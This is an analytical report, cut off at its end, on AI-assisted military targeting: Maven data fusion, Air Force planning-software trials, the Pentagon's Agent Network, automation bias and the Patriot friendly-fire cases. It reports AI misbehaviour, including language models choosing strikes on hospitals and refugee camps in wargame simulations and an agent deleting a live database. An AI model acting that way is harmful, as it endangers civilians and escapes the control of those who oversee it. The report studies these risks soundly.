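Doing the same job by hand also produces errors, some of which fusion is well suited to prevent. Probasco describes the manual process as "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors", from collecting data to matching munitions with targets. In Afghanistan in 2001, the battery ran out in a device that American troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, the coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. A map that included both the target and the troops could have shown that they were in the same place.

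Software on USS Vincennes could have rejected the false match by comparing the origin of the identification code with the airliner's position. Fusion can also reveal mistakes that can't be seen in any single report. According to Lawfare, the military used Palantir's earlier software to combine its records in Afghanistan and discovered that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

These cases make it plausible that fused pictures have prevented some wrong strikes. A firmer conclusion would require error rates for the same kind of target with and without Maven, but the published figures cover speed and staffing.

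Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, argues in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) that better systems move much of the confusion into the organisation using them rather than simply removing it. People have to maintain the databases, reconcile formats, decide who may see what and agree on what the symbols mean, and more complex systems need more of this coordination. Users who adapt the tools to their own problems can make them work very well, but different units then end up with incompatible versions.

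Maven's history supports much of this. The 18th Airborne Corps succeeded by revising the software with its developers in 90-day cycles, and Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had thrived because it had "very little structure". Now the military wants everyone to use it. The Marine Corps has told its commands to appoint a Maven lead and to find their counterparts above and below them, and Army instructors are preparing an eight-hour course for operators. Maven still saves labor if 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, but a full count of the labor would include the engineers, the instructors and the new Maven leads, along with the time that staff like Pawlak's lose to a cluttered map.

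## How software proposes plans and matches weapons to targets

Once the map shows four launchers on the coast, the staff has to decide how to respond. It could use the ship, the rocket unit or the aircraft, now or in an hour, with or without the cyberattack. Each complete plan is called a course of action, and a staff usually prepares several for the commander to choose from. According to CSIS, Maven already lets a user select a detected target and compare nearby strike assets by measures such as time to strike. Newer tools also put together the rest of the plan.

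The most detailed public evidence about such software comes from the US Air Force. Since April 2025 it has run two-week trials in Las Vegas, in which companies write planning software and military staff test it in simulated battles. The tools produce plans many times faster than people do. The quality of the plans is less clear, and a commander who receives hundreds of them has the new problem of choosing among them.

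### From intent to a course of action

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four stages, in which a staff analyses the mission, develops courses of action, tests them in a wargame or simulation, and picks one. Software that takes over the second stage starts from the commander's intent, data on the available forces and a set of constraints. For the missile battery, the intent is to get the convoy through the strait tonight and spare the fishing village. The force data include each unit's position, its weapons and their chance of destroying a launcher. Fuel, the rules of engagement and the convoy's arrival time are constraints.

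The Air Force splits the work into three functions, which Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes:

1. The software lists the actions open to the force. It could destroy the launchers, blind their radar, or leave them alone and keep watching.
2. For each action, it ranks the units and weapons that could carry it out. The Air Force calls this matching effectors.
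3. For each match, starting with the highest-ranked, it adds the support that the plan needs along the way, such as jamming, refuelling or an intelligence aircraft.

If the software omits an action at the start, the later functions never consider it.

All of this also depends on predicting what the enemy will do, and Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction can ruin the plan. Suppose the software assumes that the launchers will stay put until midnight. Every plan in which the missiles land at 11:30 will look sound, but all of them will fail if the crew drives off at 11. Having ten such plans instead of one therefore doesn't make the commander any safer.

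### Searching for the best match

Programmers define the possible plans, a formula for scoring them and the rules that no plan may break. A program called an optimiser then searches for the highest-scoring plan that follows the rules.

Suppose the commander wants to hit the launchers, which the staff values at 10 points, and an air-defence radar, worth 6. Three units are available, and the plan sends one to each target. The table gives the chance that each attack succeeds.

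| Unit | Launchers (10 points) | Radar (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 80% | 70% |
| Rocket unit | 70% | 30% |
| Aircraft with infrared-guided weapons | 90% | 80% |

Of the six possible plans, the best sends the aircraft to the launchers and the ship to the radar, for an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.2 points. A person can check six plans by hand, but ten units and ten targets allow more than 3.6 million plans that pair each unit with a different target. Good algorithms find the best plan without checking every one.

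Now suppose that cloud covers the coast and cuts the infrared weapons' chance of success to 20%. The same plan is now worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.2 points. The best plan now sends the rocket unit to the launchers and the ship to the radar, for 11.2 points. But a program whose formula omits cloud will still recommend the aircraft and display a score of 13.2, even if its search works perfectly.

An error like this recurs every cloudy day until someone corrects the formula, which fixes it everywhere at once. The 10 points and the 6 points are harder to correct because they reflect a judgement about what matters, and people may not be able to tell from the battle that the judgement was wrong.

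### Drafting a plan from text

A language model works from text instead. It has learned from a huge body of writing to predict what comes next, and it can turn an order, an intelligence summary and some doctrine into a draft plan. This suits commanders, who express their intent in sentences, and programmers don't have to define every possible plan beforehand. The US Army is testing one such planner, COA-GPT. Leaders can clarify their intent by drawing on a shared map, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

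A language model might account for cloud cover without being told to, because its training data includes text about infrared weapons and weather. But it can also write a fluent plan that relies on a ship that fired its last missile yesterday, or a plan that protects a village in the first paragraph but endangers it in the fourth. Unless the model calls another program to search, nothing guarantees that it considered better alternatives. Its mistakes can also change from one run to the next, which makes them harder to fix with a single correction.

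Developers can make a language model less likely to invent facts by restricting it to a fixed set of data that people have checked. They can also combine the two methods. The language model translates the intent into constraints, an optimiser searches for plans that meet them, and a separate program checks fuel, range and timing. The translation then becomes a weak point. The model might turn "spare the village" into a ban on aiming at the village, which would still allow a strike close enough for the blast to reach it.

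Other kinds of AI have flaws too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the McKinsey consultant David Ware points out that a targeting model trained on past operations will be biased towards what worked in them. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, prefers to start with narrow uses, where officers still have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like. This approach is hard to apply to multi-domain planning, because few officers have that sense for plans that combine aircraft, satellites and cyberattacks.

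### The DASH trials

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each of the 2025 trials covered one function. In May 2026 a larger trial, MASH, linked all three functions.

| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions | Decisions seven times faster with software | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | Officially on par with people, with some unworkable plans |
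| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figures yet |

In DASH 1, air battle managers, who direct aircraft in a fight, played a scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that teams were faster with the software and had three times as many valid solutions to work with. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, since the unaided run came first.

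For DASH 2, six companies and a team of military programmers built tools to match weapons to targets. The tools generated 30 times more options than human teams, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Officials have given different figures for the speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said recommendations arrived 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By his account, the software responded 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan, the figure given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

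Claude added that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of an infrared weapon proposed for a cloudy day. A tired officer could easily miss this error, since the weapon exists, is in range and suits the target on most days. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. One company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90% with a single correction, which suggests that most of its failures shared a cause.

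The official statement that the software was as accurate as people does not contradict Claude, because people also produce many bad plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the judges in DASH 3 found only 48% of the human plans viable and tactically valid, against 97% for the best tool.

That gap is striking, but it is between the best of several tools and human plans in general. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans. The company behind the winning tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. During a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

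The people worked outside their specialties. Most had trained for air operations, and they had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of documents to learn before the experiment, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered the contents. They also had to use unclassified approximations in place of the weapons data they knew, whereas the software had no earlier data to set aside.

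These conditions make the 48% a poor estimate of how experienced specialists would do on familiar problems. But the conditions may be a fair test of multi-domain planning, since an air officer in a real war would also face unfamiliar ships and satellites. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH 2, says he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane when he needs to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Mucheberger also sees value in a tool that suggests options he would not have thought of.

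DASH 3 provides little evidence of whether the developers had solved the problem with clouds, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers announced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are things a language model invents. But choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is an error of omission, and a team that looked only for inventions would not count it.

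Building courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan. If software got each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time (0.97 to the power of 13). People would catch some errors, but that would take time.

### Where the saved time goes

MASH gives a better estimate of the time a staff saves, because its figure includes the people's work. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and could complete five or six in that time with the software. That is roughly ten minutes per task. This is one officer's account, and the analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared. Even so, a fivefold gain for the team seems more realistic than a 400-fold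 one.

In July 2026 the Air Force ran another DASH experiment, in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for it. In the article, Ohlund said the experiments would present more problems with no perfect answer. Those problems will be harder to score, because judges can't mark a plan right or wrong when the disagreement is about which risk to take.

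Much of a headquarters' planning time goes to work that the early trials did not cover. The Air Force traditionally plans a day's flights over a 72-hour cycle, and nineteen minutes is less than half a percent of that. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) wrote that the cycle is hard to modernise because it relies on meetings, separate networks for different classification levels and heavy use of Microsoft Office. In a July 2026 study, CSET saw a chance to revisit the whole cycle with decision-support software, though it expected new risks.

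### Six thousand options and what ranking decides

More options are useful only if somebody can compare them. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read a plan, let alone account for cloud cover, but even at that pace 6,000 plans would take nearly 17 hours to review. For each of the 20 problems, that means 50 minutes to review 300 plans, about three times as long as the human teams needed to write three plans from scratch.

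The DASH 2 tools dealt with this by ranking their recommendations according to the commander's intent and the changing situation, and they often gave reasons. An officer who looks at the top three for each problem has 60 plans to read, which takes 10 minutes. But the software has already filtered out 99% of the options before the officer makes a decision. This still counts as a low level of automation on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale.

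How the software ranks plans depends on the weights it uses. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of destroying the launchers and would harm two civilians on average, while plan B has a 75% chance and would harm an average of 0.2. The software awards one point for each percentage point of success and subtracts a penalty proportional to the average number of civilians harmed.

| Penalty per civilian | Plan A | Plan B | Ranked first |
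|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80 | 74 | A |
| 10 points | 70 | 73 | B |

The plans' ranking changes at a penalty of about 8.3 points. Somebody had to choose the penalty, perhaps a programmer months earlier, and the commander may see only that plan A came first. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns planners against relying too heavily on such quantitative measures. An order to "minimise civilian harm" does not specify the penalty, and a commander who approves the top plan accepts the chosen value, possibly without knowing what it is.

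The top ten plans may also be nearly the same, with the ship firing at 11:30 in one and 11:31 in the next. A more useful display would show side by side the best plan that uses the ship, the best plan that doesn't, and the best plan that involves no strike. It would also list the assumptions the plans share, such as the launchers staying until midnight. Ohlund wants software to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions", and a few distinct plans would serve that aim better than a long list.

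### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, without an officer having to ask. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are building the system.

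The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This makes clear who gives the order, but a system that scans everything and presents a few options also has to select which developments to bring to a commander's attention. In the DASH trials, people gave the software a problem to solve. Agent Network also finds the problem, so the commander may not know which others it passed over.

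The department promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, but its announcement includes no results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that language models can't do such work reliably. He argues that a model performs a limited number of operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, so it will fail at any task that requires more computation than it performs while producing its answer. This limits quick answers, but it is much less of an obstacle for an agent that can work for longer or hand the calculation to an optimiser. Both take time, however, and the department promises target options within seconds.

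Oversight may be the more serious difficulty. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also cites a company whose agent deleted a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices are now building their own agents. The official said tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible.

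### Language models in simulated wars

A planning tool can also propose something unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose language models for this: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another prompt then summarised the results for the next turn. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

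The menu included strikes on five types of military target, five types of "dual-use" target that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five types of civilian target, including hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. The figure was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

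All three models struck civilian targets. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%, which would correspond to 5 to 20 of a model's 30 simulations. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average expected toll of a dual-use or civilian strike was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, this average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

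Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of the possible total. That rate would still be grounds for dismissing a human planner who proposed bombing a refugee camp.

The test is weaker evidence about a planning tool in a headquarters. The models played whole countries, with no commander to give them rules of engagement and no lawyer to reject a target, and they had to choose from a menu that included "refugee camp". Because the same model controlled every country, one copy's aggression could provoke the others. The test had no human group for comparison. The death tolls are rough, as Drinkall acknowledges, since each depends on three past attacks and ignores the time of day and the local population. Military targets had no death toll, so bombing a command bunker under an apartment block would have added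 nothing to the score.

The models are also old. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse. The difference between models in identical scenarios is the result most likely to last. LLaMA chose nearly four times as many strikes on civilian targets as Gemini, so a military that picks a model for its speed or price may also affect how often the software proposes unlawful attacks. Buyers could run this kind of test on any new model before using it.

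Developers can remove hospitals and refugee camps from a planning tool's list of targets, but they can't do the same with bridges and power stations, because the law allows attacks on some of them. The tool needs data on who uses each one, and somebody has to decide how many civilian lives an attack on it is worth.

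## Why human approval of machine-selected targets can fail

The Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that a commander makes every decision to strike. The protection this offers depends on what the commander can find out before deciding. The record of the decision will look the same whether the commander studied the original image or read only the software's label.

### What a useful check requires

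An officer who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes needs information from another source, such as a drone crew that can see the trucks. Without it, the officer can judge only whether the software's label looks plausible. The officer also needs time to use the information, and must know what a launcher looks like and how the detector tends to go wrong. The officer must have the authority to reject a target and must not suffer for using it. If a headquarters demands an explanation for every launcher that gets away but never hears about the trucks it hits by mistake, its officers will learn to approve targets.

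*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a similar list by Schwarz. That list also requires the machine to be predictable, transparent and well tested, but it doesn't mention penalties for refusing.

The overload that led armed forces to adopt this software also makes its output harder for people to check. A headquarters with enough analysts to examine every image would not need a detector to pick out the trucks. Once a headquarters relies on the detector, it moves its analysts to other work, and the approving officer loses an independent source to check the detector against. The officer also has less time for each target as the software nominates more of them. Ten officers who each work ten hours a day can spend six minutes on each target if the software nominates 1,000 a day, but only 36 seconds if it nominates 10,000.

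### A hypothetical: ten times as many nominations

In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors, so they approve 50 wrong targets. If the software speeds up and nominates 10,000 targets with the same error rate, and the hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they approve 800 wrong targets.

| Nominations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
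|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

Nominations rise tenfold, while the number of wrong targets approved rises sixteenfold, from 50 to 800. Most of the increase comes from volume, since reviewers who stayed as careful as before would still approve 500 wrong targets. To get back to 50, reviewers would have to catch 95% of the errors, or, if they kept catching 20%, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6%.

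Checking targets for errors also doesn't settle whether the force should attack so many. The law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them. Armies have held back partly because they could not find more targets. He imagines a staff that used to identify 100 targets a year and now has software that produces 50 a day. Reviewers could correctly approve every one of these and still take part in far more destruction than before.

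### What monitoring does to people

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. Errors of commission occur when people follow wrong advice from a machine, for example by approving a strike on a milk lorry. Errors of omission occur when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who only approves or rejects nominations has little chance of correcting omissions, because a launcher that the software missed never appears in the queue.

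More accurate software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. It is partly sensible for a reviewer to check less carefully after 500 correct nominations in a row, but the reviewer may then miss the next wrong one.

People who only monitor also lose situational awareness. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the program fail. People who had left the work to the program understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do after it failed. The loss of awareness was smaller among those who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working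 things out to passively receiving answers. An officer who approves the label on the coastal trucks is in a similar position. An officer who has never compared a launcher's outline with a truck's has little knowledge to draw on when the label is wrong.

People can also lose the skill itself over months and years. In 2009, ice on parts of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the plane, and it crashed. In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues report concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills by giving them so few chances to fly in difficult conditions. They also blame the large number of confusing alarms, so skill decay was at most one of several causes.

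### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. A statement in Hansard (2004), Parliament's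 official record, also attributed the incident to Patriot's broad criteria for recognising such missiles and to rules of engagement that did too little to protect an aircraft without a working identification signal.

The crew therefore had a label from the software and no identification signal to contradict it. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating on its own because of its communications equipment. British investigators thought a better view of the wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. But refusing to fire would also have been dangerous, because if the label had been right, the missile would have hit the battery.

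Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how commanders tried to add a human check after this shootdown. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Then interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

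The extra step that commanders had added as a safeguard triggered the launch, because the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

By his account, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, and it then cut training, put less experienced people in the crews, and ignored his 1992 warnings. The training relied on drills with set procedures. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied". These skills decayed because of the Army's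 training choices as well as automation.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. These are too few cases to estimate how often such errors would occur in another war. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to investigate, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Mackworth's wartime experiments with the clock-like dial suggest that nobody can stay alert for that long.

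The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Hawley doubts that a larger role is enough. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require.

Strict human control also weakened missile defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq happened to fire no more such missiles.

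### How the Navy used a similar system

Like the Army's Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system can identify threats and fire at them without a human order. In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used these systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Aegis crews can also turn on some automatic functions separately, whereas Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing.

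A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that identification equipment might be faulty and told them to have as many aircraft as possible examine an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct signal came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy, so a Tornado with failed equipment might also have been shot down under that rule.

The Navy preferred human judgment, yet USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after its crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong, even though the Aegis system had the correct figure. The Vincennes and Patriot cases are 15 years apart and the two systems had different missions, so we cannot conclude from them which approach kills fewer friendly forces and civilians. They do show that an organisation can use doctrine, staffing and training to make its people rely more or less on the machine, and that both choices can fail.

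### How 9,000 civilians responded to advice

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that time pressure and automation bias "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The Patriot missile system shows that this can happen. Experiments are better evidence of how often it happens, but their results are mixed.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds. In each, they saw a picture of a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

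The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the text described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth people got no advice.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate varied with a person's score on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% near the average score, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The average was only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people who knew a little about AI relied on it more than those who knew almost nothing.

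Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but the curve measures reliance, which includes correctly changing a wrong answer after good advice. Some separate evidence suggests that knowledge of AI improved people's choices. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The high-knowledge end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

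People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by only about two percentage points.

The researchers defend using members of the public by arguing that junior military personnel do this kind of task and have no obvious reason to behave differently. A public sample can show which conditions make people rely more on a machine, but it is a poor guide to how often trained operators make mistakes, because operators know their equipment, work in teams and answer for the results. The participants had nothing at stake. They also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing, so it would have been reasonable for them to defer to almost any adviser.

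### Cadets, officers and operators

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the study's statistical model. Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

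The comparison suggests that education helps but cannot prove it. Cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, although the model adjusts for this. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when far more people had used AI.

In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI, a behavior called algorithm aversion, in about 45% of rounds. That figure would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, but it is probably too high because it seems to include people who kept a right answer after the AI had agreed with it. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if the researchers had counted every easier round with an AI adviser (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

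Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no automation bias.

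This is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. Workload may matter too, since an officer who hesitates over a few cases in a study may not hesitate over hundreds in a war. General reluctance also doesn't separate bad nominations from good ones. If reviewers reject one machine nomination in five regardless of its quality, they will stop only a fifth of the errors, along with a fifth of the correct targets.

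Senior officers seem to have reasonable views about which military AI systems deserve trust. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they trusted each of a set of hypothetical systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control and the system followed international regulation.

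The officers in this survey knew each system's precision because the description stated it, but an officer in a war has to estimate it, perhaps after the enemy has changed its decoys. Officers may also approve a system despite their doubts, which Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls a serious problem. Asking people whether they trust a system therefore doesn't establish what they will do. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that instead monitored what people did in realistic simulations involving lethal force. The results suggest that people with an AI aid may not always take its data into account.

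### What changes reliance

People sometimes do better by leaving the machine alone. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer sets the climb angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Hawley likewise accepts that a crew facing a large missile attack may have to let Patriot operate automatically. But engineers can test a catapult launch repeatedly under nearly the same conditions, which they cannot do for a coastal road where the enemy disguises its launchers as lorries.

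When people do have to check targets, the design of the display affects how much they rely on the software. In the Israeli experiments, people were less willing to approve strikes based on software than strikes based on human intelligence, but more detailed information removed this gap. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result also concerns willingness to approve strikes, so it doesn't show whether the extra detail helped people reject the wrong targets. If the detail made good and bad nominations equally convincing, it would have removed the aversion to software without improving the check.

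According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study, the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For the coastal trucks, this would favour showing the officer the image and asking what it contains before revealing the label. The officer's judgement would then be somewhat more independent of the machine's, but the extra step would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

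Armed forces favour training as the remedy, but the evidence for it is limited. The West Point study compares two groups and does not test a training course. After 2003, the Army increased oversight of Patriot's engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's labels. But in 2017, Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Courses had not become much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

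A headquarters could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting nominations it knows to be wrong, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. It should also record how many correct nominations the reviewers reject, because reviewers who refused everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors would need to appear at busy times and resemble the software's real mistakes, and a separate safeguard would have to stop anyone from acting on them. If reviewers caught only 20 out of 100, the commander could slow the flow of nominations until they caught more.

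## What is known about civilian harm from AI-assisted targeting

In a real war, unlike in a test with planted errors, a military can learn how well its reviewers did only by investigating strikes afterwards. Few such investigations are public. The available evidence comes mainly from press reports on Israel's war in Gaza, a count of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived, and two individual cases, an attack on a vehicle in Syria and the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026.

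Attributing a death to software depends on whether the strike would have happened without it. Finding software somewhere in the kill chain is not enough, because the error may have come from elsewhere. A detector can misclassify a milk lorry as a launcher, but it can also correctly identify a vehicle whose passengers an officer then mistakes for fighters. Software can also display an address that was already wrong in an older database.

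### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

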